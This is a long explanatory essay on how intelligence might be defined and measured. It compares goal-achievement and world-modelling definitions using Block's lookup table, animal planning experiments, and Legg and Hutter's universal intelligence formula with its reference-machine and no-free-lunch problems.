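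However, an agent can learn to climb without planning. The simple learner sometimes climbs at random. If it credited climbing with the large reward one cycle later, and not only with the initial reward of zero, climbing would soon have the higher average reward. AI researchers call this kind of learning model-free because the agent stores how well each action has turned out but doesn't represent what the action leads to.

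The two kinds of agent may behave identically until something changes. Suppose both see somebody remove the slide and leave the ladder. An agent with a good enough model can work out that climbing no longer leads to a reward. The model-free learner will keep climbing until enough unrewarded climbs have brought the average down. The modelling definition counts only the first agent's success as intelligent. But a defender of the goal-achievement definition can easily reply that if planning helps when things change, a test with enough changes will give the planner a higher score, so the definition doesn't need to mention planning.

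### A machine with all the answers

That reply would fail if an agent could cope with every change without considering any scenario. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that might do this for conversation. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could, in principle, list all those in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps basing its lines on how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the questioner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

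The machine has a sensible answer to everything, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but we can't judge that person's ability from them.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He doesn't require that process to be human. Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent, and so could a machine whose designers gave it general ways to learn and solve problems. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than to say that one person is more intelligent than another.

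Nobody could build Block's machine, at least for an hour-long conversation in ordinary English. Block assumes there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, so a sequence of a hundred allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Coelho Mollo sets the example aside partly for this reason, but Block argues that a claim about what intelligence is has to hold in imaginary cases too. Block also considers a revised definition, which requires an agent to respond sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He regards this as a concession to his view, because the definition now includes a condition on what happens inside the agent.

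Legg and Hutter accept the opposite conclusion. Their measure depends only on performance, so an agent that did well in a wide range of environments by using a gigantic table would be highly intelligent, however absurd its method. They also argue that if an agent's understanding affects its performance in some environment, their measure already includes it, and if it never does, there is no practical reason to care about it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, a purely behavioural definition could exclude the machine.

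The modelling definition explains Block's verdict well. The programmers imagined the possible conversations, and the machine only stores the results. It picks at random from the replies that fit, regardless of where the conversation would lead, even though its list of complete conversations arguably represents possible futures.

Another of Block's examples fits the modelling definition less well. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so works out what you would type in answer to any question. This computer has a very detailed model, but Block is inclined to say that it isn't intelligent either, because it is calculating the movements of particles rather than thinking about the question. A defender of the modelling definition could agree, because the computer doesn't use its model to pursue goals of its own. She could also disagree, because a perfect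 simulation of a person considering her options might contain something that considers options. People's intuitions about such a case are probably too unreliable to decide between definitions.

The two definitions will mostly agree about agents that could actually exist. Any lookup table small enough to build will leave out most situations, and an agent that depends on it will fail in them. Legg and Hutter's measure gives the agent a lower score for these failures, and the modelling definition identifies their cause, which is that the agent doesn't model possible scenarios.

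### Natural selection

The two definitions seem to treat natural selection differently. Without any foresight, it has produced eyes, wings, sonar and brains, and has fitted organisms to almost every environment on Earth. Organisms vary, some leave more descendants than others, and the features they pass on become more common. Cross and colleagues describe natural selection as a flexible way of solving problems without cognition, similar in form to learning from rewards. Craik's closest example from inanimate nature works in much the same way. A trickle of water runs down a mountain and smooths a channel for the larger flow that follows.

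If we attribute goals to natural selection, it achieves a great many of them, so it would seem quite intelligent if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. But it isn't intelligent at all if intelligence requires modelling possible scenarios, because it tests every design on living organisms instead of modelling the results first. Most people would probably agree that it isn't intelligent, since we admire the design of an eye without thinking that the process behind it was clever.

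But natural selection's lack of foresight also affects its results. It can't favour a mutation for being useful in a thousand generations, so it is like the agent that always rests at the bottom of the slide. In a giraffe, the nerve that connects the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops round a large artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. The same route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors. As necks grew longer, lengthening the nerve a little at a time did less harm than rerouting it. An engineer with a drawing of the whole animal would have moved the nerve, but natural selection didn't, because no intermediate step towards a better route was an improvement.

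This weakens natural selection as a counterexample to the goal-achievement definition. On a test that included problems like the giraffe's nerve, natural selection would score lower for its poor solutions, regardless of how it reached them. Its slowness would also lower its score, since it may need thousands of generations to solve a problem that a person could solve in an afternoon. Natural selection shows that a process can solve many problems without a model, but not that it can solve them as well as a process that has one.

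### Must a good agent contain a model?

Perhaps no agent can succeed at enough different goals without a model. If so, any agent that met the goal-achievement definition would also meet the modelling definition, and the modelling definition would add nothing. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a robot can behave intelligently by responding directly to what it senses.

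Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", seems to rule out Brooks's view. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. But according to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than their title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this set of responses as a model of the system.

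But a regulator's response may be the same in every state. A paperweight holds paper down by sitting on it, whether there is a strong breeze, a light one or none. It regulates the paper's position very well, but it doesn't contain a model of the wind in any useful sense.

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can achieve many different goals. They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions available, and can eventually reach any state from any other. Each goal is a series of steps in a given order, such as a robot cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, and then returning to its charger. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer to repair it.

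The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate. If δ = 0.1, for example, its chance of success must be at least 90% of the best possible. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or how it learned.

Under these conditions, the agent's policy, which is the complete rule for what it would do given any history and any goal, is enough to reconstruct the probabilities that govern its world. If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the reconstructed value is at most

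√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent does 90% as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, its error for an event with a probability of one half is at most about 0.075. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, the maximum error falls to about 0.0075. The agent therefore needs a more accurate model to achieve longer goals, or to achieve the same goals more reliably. But it might not know that a rare event is possible. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the 101-step agent's error may be almost five times that probability.

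In the proof, an observer recovers the probabilities by offering the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose a robot's world contains a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes, but the observer doesn't know this figure. She offers the robot two goals, both of which involve pushing the door 100 times. The robot achieves one if the door opens at most *r* times and the other if it opens more than *r* times, and its first action commits it to one of them. A good agent bets on "more than" when *r* is 10 and "at most" when *r* is 95. A perfect agent switches when *r* is about 70, so the observer can find the probability by watching for the switch. A less reliable agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate rougher. The observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every state.

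The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. If the robot's goal is to have the door open immediately, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Pushing may be the best action whether it works 70% or 20% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals gives no informative bounds on these probabilities. An agent with only immediate goals can therefore achieve them as well as possible without a model, and Brooks's robots might succeed at simple tasks in the same way.

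They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They randomly generated a world with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, and varied how much training each agent had. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result doesn't seem to depend on near-perfect agents, at least in a world this small.

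The agent's success matters here. Other theorems show how to attribute beliefs and preferences to an agent from its choices, but Richens and colleagues point out that this is sometimes possible even for an agent that acts at random and so has learned nothing about its world. Their method recovers the actual probabilities, because an agent that had them badly wrong could not have done so well.

The theorem shows that wide, far-sighted success requires the information that a model would contain. But the agent need not use this information to consider what might happen, and Richens and colleagues say they haven't proved that it plans. A version of Block's table that listed a good action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could work out the probabilities from the table, although the table represents no scenarios and compares none. So the theorem brings the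 two definitions closer, but Block's objection still separates them.

The word "model" can make this gap easy to miss. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), AI researchers use "world model" for many kinds of system, including ones that predict how an environment will change, generate video, or predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean only a set of approximately correct probabilities for what each action will lead to.

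Their assumptions are also far from ordinary life. No animal can see the complete state of its world, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information. A more basic obstacle is that nobody can set an animal the required goals, even though the proof needs only a small subset of the possible ones. For example, nobody can instruct a crow to push a door a hundred times and bet on how often it will open.

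### Rats, spiders and ravens

Biologists have to look for models in simpler ways. They often change something that matters to an animal, then see whether the animal takes the change into account before it has had a chance to learn from the consequences. The same test distinguished the two agents when somebody removed the slide.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic experiment of this kind in 1981. Their rats earned one type of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another type for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned pellets and others ill after eating the free ones, so each group came to dislike one type. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered food. The rats that had learned to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

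A model-free learner would not do this, because pressing the lever had always led to good results, and no food arrived during the test to reveal that pressing now produced something nasty. The rats seem to have combined the knowledge that the lever produces these pellets with the knowledge that these pellets are bad. The free pellets rule out the possibility that illness had simply made the rats less active, because both groups had been ill.

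A rival explanation is that the lever reminded the rats of the pellets and became unpleasant itself, without any thought about what pressing would do. Later experimenters addressed this by training rats to perform two different actions for two different foods. After they spoiled one food, the rats favoured the action that had earned the other. Adams also found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing for a food they no longer wanted. The same animal can apparently act on a model at first and on habit later, so whether a rat has a model may have no single answer, even for one rat and one lever.

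The model in these experiments only has to link an action to its immediate result. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, seems to model a longer sequence. In an experiment that Cross and colleagues review, a spider climbed a tower from which it could see two displays, one containing lures made from dead prey spiders and the other containing pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each display. The apparatus stood in water, which *Portia* avoids, so the spider had to climb down, walk away from the prey and find the start of the correct walkway. As soon as it left the tower, the experimenters removed the contents of both displays. The correct walkway was chosen by 251 spiders and the wrong one by 15, a success rate of about 94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

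Cross and colleagues argue that the spiders could not have inherited the solution, because the experimenters decided at random which walkway would lead to the prey. They also argue that the spiders could not have learned it by trial and error, because each spider took part only once and had never seen the apparatus before. The researchers conclude that *Portia*'s ability to plan a detour is innate, but that the spider uses this ability flexibly to find solutions that are not innate.

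This is good evidence against simple learning from rewards, but it doesn't show how much the spider represents. From the tower, it might follow the walkway with its eyes from the prey back to the near end, remember that spot and go there. That would take memory and an unusually good inborn rule for looking, but the spider wouldn't have to imagine two journeys and compare them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the plan didn't have to include every turn. Once the spider was on the right walkway, it only had to continue to the end.

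Other experiments support the idea that *Portia* keeps some representation of its prey. In one, experimenters let a spider prepare to attack, then hid the prey behind a shutter for 90 seconds, sometimes swapping it for a different species before raising the shutter. Fewer spiders attacked after a swap. Turning the same prey to face another way made no detectable difference, so the spiders were apparently not reacting to just any change in the scene.

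*Portia* also solves problems by trial and error. Experimenters placed spiders on an island in a tray of water, and the spiders could try to leave by leaping or swimming. The experimenters made only one method work by using a small scoop to make waves, which carried the spider forward if it chose correctly and back to the island if it didn't. Spiders whose first attempt succeeded usually repeated it, and those that failed usually switched. The spiders had no way to work out the answer in advance, so testing plans in their heads would not have helped.

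In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported an experiment that tested whether ravens plan over much longer periods. Five ravens learned to use a stone tool to get food out of a box. The experimenters took the box away and later offered the birds a choice between the tool and several useless objects. The ravens usually chose the tool, kept it and used it when the box came back, even after a delay of 17 hours. They did similarly well with a token they could exchange for food.

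Association is a stronger rival explanation here. The tool had led to food many times during training and the other objects had not, so a raven might pick the tool because it had become valuable in itself, without planning ahead. In 2018 Johan Lind showed that a simulation that learned only by association could reproduce the ravens' results. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the ravens were planning or had learned a preference, though the simulation doesn't prove that ravens learn only by association. A better test would borrow from the experiments with rats. If a raven saw somebody destroy the box and then stopped choosing the tool, without ever trying it on the broken box, attraction to the tool alone would be a much less plausible explanation.

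### More and better models

Even if these animals all use models, that doesn't mean they can be ranked by intelligence. The brains of most jumping spiders would fit on a pinhead. Biologists estimate that even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons, compared with about 85 billion in a human. If planning one detour is enough for intelligence, a very small brain can be intelligent, and the modelling definition needs a way to measure how much more intelligent other animals are.

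One model can be better than another by being more accurate, covering more kinds of event, reaching further into the future or allowing an agent to compare more alternatives. Two models can rank differently on these measures. A chess program may consider millions of positions many moves ahead, but only in chess, while a *Portia* spider plans a short walk through a place it has never seen. The modelling definition doesn't specify how to weigh depth against breadth, just as the goal-achievement definition doesn't specify how to weigh one goal against another.

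Coelho Mollo suggests a more modest role for models. He defines intelligence by behaviour, and treats representation as part of the explanation for some kinds of intelligent behaviour. The most general and flexible behaviour probably requires representations that an agent can store, reuse and combine in new ways, somewhat as people combine words into sentences. Navigation may require only something like a map, and less flexible behaviour something simpler still. On this view, knowing what sort of model an agent has helps to explain its success and predict where it will fail, but does not determine whether it is intelligent.

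He also points out that some of the representations can be outside the agent. People rely on written language, landmarks and one another. The person who planned her walk home may have had very little idea of the route until she looked at the map, and without it she might well have taken longer to get home than the pigeon.

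## Can success in all environments be reduced to one number?

Neither the goal-achievement definition nor the modelling definition includes a rule for adding up an agent's successes. Legg and Hutter proposed one when they turned their informal definition into a formula that gives every possible agent a single number, its universal intelligence. Unlike an IQ score, this number doesn't depend on how any other agent performs. If the formula captures what people mean by intelligence, crows, people and programs can all be ranked on one scale, even if nobody can work out their exact positions.

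### Building the formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In their example, a player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "1" earns an average of 50 cents a round. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that player averages only 18 cents a round, while one who notices the bias and switches to "2" averages 81.

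Formally, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. An agent is any rule that gives the probability of each possible action after each possible history. Nothing else about the agent affects its score, so the formula treats a person at a keyboard the same way as Block's lookup table. It also doesn't account for how much computation the agent needs. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

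The formula needs a single number for the agent's success in each environment. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by about 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

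AI researchers often settle this with a discount rate, which makes each reward count for a little less than the one before. But at 5% per cycle, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks require longer plans. Legg and Hutter didn't want a measure with an adjustable setting, so they include only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The playground slide qualifies because its rewards halve every cycle. An agent's success in an environment, *V*, is then its expected total reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The choice between early and late rewards remains, but it is now part of each environment.

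Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, and they point out that there is no evidence that the physical universe falls outside this set. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight in an average.

Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests often rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 next. The expected answer is 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations, so they give simpler environments more weight.

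They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition requires choosing a reference machine. This is a universal computer, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can run, given a suitable translation.

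Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity *K* has a weight of 2^(−*K*). This is the probability that someone who wrote down coin tosses as ones and zeros would begin by writing its shortest program. On the machines that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of another, so all the weights add up to at most 1. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is the sum, over every environment *μ* in the range, of its success multiplied by the weight:

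Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment where an agent could hardly predict what it would see next but would get the full reward whatever it did.

### Where agents fall on the scale

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern, though it gets some reward in environments that reward every agent. Deep Blue plays chess almost perfectly, but chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue also does badly at nearly everything else. A simple learner that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed ranks above both, because it can exploit basic patterns in many environments. Learners with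 longer memories rank higher still, and an agent that can plan two steps ahead ranks above those.

These rankings match most people's intuitions, but they rest on general arguments rather than calculated scores. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The arguments are also much harder to make for complicated agents. Legg and Hutter say that humans should do well in extremely simple environments, but that the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. They wonder whether human universal intelligence is "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms", and say that only experiments could settle it.

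AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the maximum score by definition, though no computer could run it. It starts with the formula's weights for all computable environments, then rules out or downgrades environments as evidence comes in. It considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

The formula can also be understood as a test in a single environment. This environment is like a games room where a hidden lottery assigns each visitor one game, with probability equal to the game's weight. A visitor's expected reward is then the weighted average of her expected rewards in all the games. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions, every measure based on weighted average success is equivalent to success in one such environment. Legg and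 Hutter's formula therefore measures skill in a particular games room, where the reference machine determines the probability of each game.

### Two agents and two machines

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent X scores 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, while agent Y scores 0.4 in A and 1.0 in B. Now suppose that another reference machine swaps the two complexities:

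| Reference machine | Complexity of A and B | X's total | Y's total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 5 | 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119 | 0.4/8 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.081 | X |
| Alternative | 5 and 3 | 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 ≈ 0.053 | 0.4/32 + 1.0/8 ≈ 0.138 | Y |

Each agent does exactly as well in each environment as before. X leads whenever A has more than 1.6 times B's weight, so the ranking depends on whether A's shortest program is at least one bit shorter than B's.

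The complexity of a thing can depend on the reference machine, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language made for statistics may calculate a standard deviation with one short command, while another language needs several lines. Legg and Hutter reply that the difference has a limit. Any universal machine can simulate any other if it first reads a translation program, so switching machines can never add more to a complexity than the length of that program. A translation program of a few hundred bits hardly matters if the thing described has a complexity of a billion bits.

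This limit still allows large changes in the weights, because each additional bit halves an environment's weight. A translation program of only ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. A few bits make the most difference to the simplest environments, which also contribute most of the total. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

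For a more extreme example, we can add a rule about chess to an ordinary reference machine. If a program begins with 1, the machine runs a game of chess against a fixed opponent. If it begins with 0000, the machine ignores those four digits and runs the rest as before. This machine is still universal, but chess now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2, while everything else combined has a weight of at most 1/16. If a win is worth 1 and Deep Blue wins nine games out of ten, it scores at least 0.45. The simple learner, which loses at chess, scores no more than about 0.06. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes his 2009 proof that, for any environment, some reference machine makes every agent's intelligence depend almost entirely on its success in that environment.

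### Heaven and hell

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that even the best agents don't do well on every machine. Hutter helped devise the measure, and the paper describes its results as "entirely negative".

Any computable policy can score close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter's example is an agent that does nothing. Imagine an environment that works as usual while the agent does nothing, giving it whatever rewards an idle agent would normally get. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. A suitable reference machine has a very short program for this environment and so gives it nearly all the weight. On that machine, an agent that acts loses almost all further reward, so no agent can score much higher than the idle one. The maximum score may be low,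 but we can choose the machine so that the idle agent comes as close to it as we like.

Conversely, AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI does, but it can score close to zero with a different one. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that always gives zero reward to agents that start by going left and the maximum reward to all others. If a new reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards.

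We can also keep the measure fixed and change the universal machine that sets AIXI's starting beliefs. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from some foolish policy will end its rewards forever, it will follow that policy unless it expects the policy to bring almost no reward, since it would then have little to lose by departing. An AIXI that follows the foolish policy can score close to the minimum on the original scale.

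The choice of machine matters less when an agent only has to predict. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts AIXI with compression and prediction, which work for any choice of universal machine. Someone who predicts tomorrow's weather finds out tomorrow whether she was right, whatever she predicted, so a bad starting assumption leads to only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent that has to act sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it is convinced that leaving its chair leads to hell, it will stay seated and never find out that it is wrong.

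Leike and Hutter also show that dropping the weights doesn't avoid the problem. One agent would rank above another under any positive weights if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but no such pair of agents exists when all computable environments are included.

The proof supposes that one agent, say an adult, does at least as well as another, say a toddler, in every environment and better in some, and finds a contradiction. If the adult does better somewhere, the two must act differently after some identical history. Suppose that after a certain ten events the adult picks up a pen and the toddler picks up a spoon. Another environment could reproduce those ten events, then give the maximum reward forever to anyone who picks up the spoon and nothing to anyone else. This environment is easy to compute, because its program needs only a short history and one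 action. The toddler does better there, so the adult isn't at least as good everywhere. Leike and Hutter call such cases "buddy environments", and every policy has them. The game with the twenty $10 notes is one, because a player who isn't intelligent enough to say "yes" to the thirteenth note does better in it.

Even the easiest comparisons depend on a judgement about which environments matter. Most buddy environments are absurd, and the spoon example wouldn't stop anyone from ranking an adult above a toddler, but that ranking requires giving such environments little or no weight.

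### No free lunch

Giving every environment the same weight, which might seem a neutral way to avoid that judgement, is possible only when the number of environments is finite. For the finite case, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers algorithms that search for the best of many options by trying one after another. It proves that any two of these algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, as long as repeated tries of the same option aren't counted.

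For example, three boxes may each contain a prize, and all eight possible arrangements count equally. Someone opens the first box and finds a prize. Each unopened box has a prize in two of the four remaining arrangements, so she has no reason to open one rather than the other. Whatever she finds, and however many boxes there are, she learns nothing about the boxes she hasn't opened. Likewise, if all possible landscapes count equally, an algorithm that climbs uphill is no better at finding a summit than one that heads downhill.

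The usual reply is that our world isn't like this. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that if every sequence of sky colours were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would leave green just as likely as blue tomorrow. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all the problems in a set are equally likely, every algorithm has the same average performance only in the special case where shuffling the values in any of the problems always gives another problem in the set. Shuffling the height of every square metre of Switzerland, for example, would produce a landscape of needles and pits that no walker has ever had to cross.

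*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that "our world is massively structured" and that general learning is possible because learners can exploit this structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks' built-in biases suit that structure.

This reply successfully defends the possibility of a general learner that does well in our world, but it doesn't justify a particular set of weights. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) stresses that the theorems were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. They show that an algorithm does well only to the extent that it suits the problems it is applied to. Saying that some problems are more common than others doesn't show which algorithm to use, because a favourite algorithm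 might fail on the common ones. Wolpert also argues that researchers who use Kolmogorov complexity to refute the theorems have simply assumed a particular distribution of problems.

Even trusting a good track record involves an assumption about the world. Wolpert compares a scientist who chooses whichever method has predicted best so far with another who chooses whichever has predicted worst. Over all possible worlds, the second scientist wins as often as the first. No sensible person would choose methods the second way, but Wolpert says nobody has yet formally stated what we must be assuming about the world when we reject it.

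Lattimore and Hutter prove that if simple problems are more likely, a preference for simplicity gives some algorithm an advantage over guessing, though they call this result "extremely weak". They also show how this preference can mislead. For example, if each of the sixteen four-digit strings of zeros and ones, from 0000 to 1111, is labeled with its first digit, a learner that has seen only the first eight has seen only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight. A learner that sees a random selection usually finds the right rule.

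*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) proves, without using averages, that every learner fails at some task at which another learner succeeds. Together with Leike and Hutter's result, this means an agent can be general in the sense of doing well across a chosen range of environments, but not in the sense of doing at least as well as every rival in every environment.

### The search for a natural machine

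Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. If researchers could say what makes a machine natural, they could exclude the unnatural ones and perhaps find that the rest give largely similar results.

One idea is to choose the smallest machine. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting its number of internal states and symbols, and Hibbard mentions choosing the machine with the fewest states. This would probably rule out a machine with a special rule for chess. But there are many ways to build a computer and count its parts, and a design that needs few states may need more symbols. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the formula into a practical test, calls the choice of machine perhaps its most worrying potential problem, though it reports similar results after minor changes to one simple machine.

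Another idea is to identify the most natural universal machines by how often a random process visits them. In the process Markus Müller described in 2010, a jump from one machine to another is more likely if the translation program is short. Müller proved that the process never settles into stable visit frequencies, so it can't identify the most natural machines.

A researcher could instead require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some ordinary one. Leike and Hutter object that she would then have to choose the ordinary machine. Their calculations also suggest that the requirement wouldn't exclude all the bad machines. The machine that favours a given policy can imitate an ordinary one with about ten extra bits, even if it penalises departures from the policy by a factor of around 1,000. The length of the translation in the other direction depends partly on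 the length of the favoured policy's description, which is very short for a policy such as "do nothing".

Alexander and colleagues suggest looking for symmetry. They allow punishments as well as rewards, so scores can be negative. Some agents, such as one that ignores both rewards and punishments, would behave in exactly the same way if the two were swapped. It seems reasonable that such agents should score zero. The paper proves that this condition is equivalent to one that looks more demanding, in which an agent that seeks punishment exactly as another seeks reward should have the same score with the opposite sign. A machine with this property would give the scale a meaningful zero, which IQ lacks. But many different weightings are symmetric. One could split nearly all the weight equally between a long series of chess games and a reversed version that punishes winning and rewards losing.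 A program that could only play chess, and noticed after the first game which result was rewarded, would then score near the top.

### Are simple environments more likely?

Even if researchers found a natural machine, they would still need a reason to care more about environments that it can describe briefly. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but reject their use of Occam's razor. They find the word "simplicity" vague, and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They note that simple things exist alongside complex ones, such as elementary particles alongside galaxies, or single people alongside nations. They accept that simple hypotheses can be easier to compute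 with, but not that this makes them more likely to be true.

The charge of vagueness applies better to Occam's razor in general than to Legg and Hutter, whose definition of simplicity is exact once they have chosen a machine. Their weights can also be partly defended without assuming anything about what the world is like. Only finitely many programs have fewer than a million bits, while infinitely many have more. For infinitely many positive weights to have a finite total, all but finitely many must be tiny. Almost all very complex environments must therefore count for very little under any such weighting. But this is no reason to count a three-bit environment for more than a five-bit one, and the comparison of X and Y depended on differences of that kind.

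Dominitz and Manski also question whether averaging is the right way to combine the results. In decision theory, a sensible person first rules out any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, but there is no single best rule for choosing among the rest. She can average over the possibilities, as Legg and Hutter do, choose the option with the best worst case, or minimise her maximum regret, which is the furthest she could fall short of the best option available.

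We can also use these rules to compare agents. X's worst result is 0.2 and Y's is 0.4, so Y has the better worst case. X scores 0.8 below Y in environment B, while Y scores only 0.5 below X in environment A, so Y also has the smaller maximum regret. Y ranks higher under both rules on either reference machine, because neither rule uses weights.

That apparent advantage disappears when the range includes every computable environment. Ruling out inferior policies eliminates none of them, because Leike and Hutter showed that every policy does better than any given rival in some environment. The worst case is the same for every agent, because one environment never gives any reward. Every agent's maximum regret is also as large as it can be, because some environments give no reward for what that agent does and the maximum reward for something else. Of the three rules, only the average can distinguish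 between agents over such a wide range, which is a good reason for Legg and Hutter to use one.

### An election among environments

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, looks for a way to compare agents without adding up scores. He objects that the formula depends on the reference machine and is biased towards simple environments. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

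His alternative is to treat environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. The size of the difference doesn't matter, much as a chess player's rating depends on whether she wins, not by how much. Alexander defends ignoring the size by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 produces an otherwise equivalent environment.

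If we treat environments as voters, majority rule can fail to produce a consistent ranking of agents. Suppose one environment ranks three agents in the order X, Y, Z, another in the order Y, Z, X, and a third in the order Z, X, Y. A majority ranks X above Y, a majority ranks Y above Z, and a majority ranks Z above X. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, any voting rule that always produces a consistent ranking and meets two reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. The conditions are that a unanimous preference always wins, and that the result between two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. Here the dictator would be a single environment, and all comparisons of intelligence would depend on success in it.

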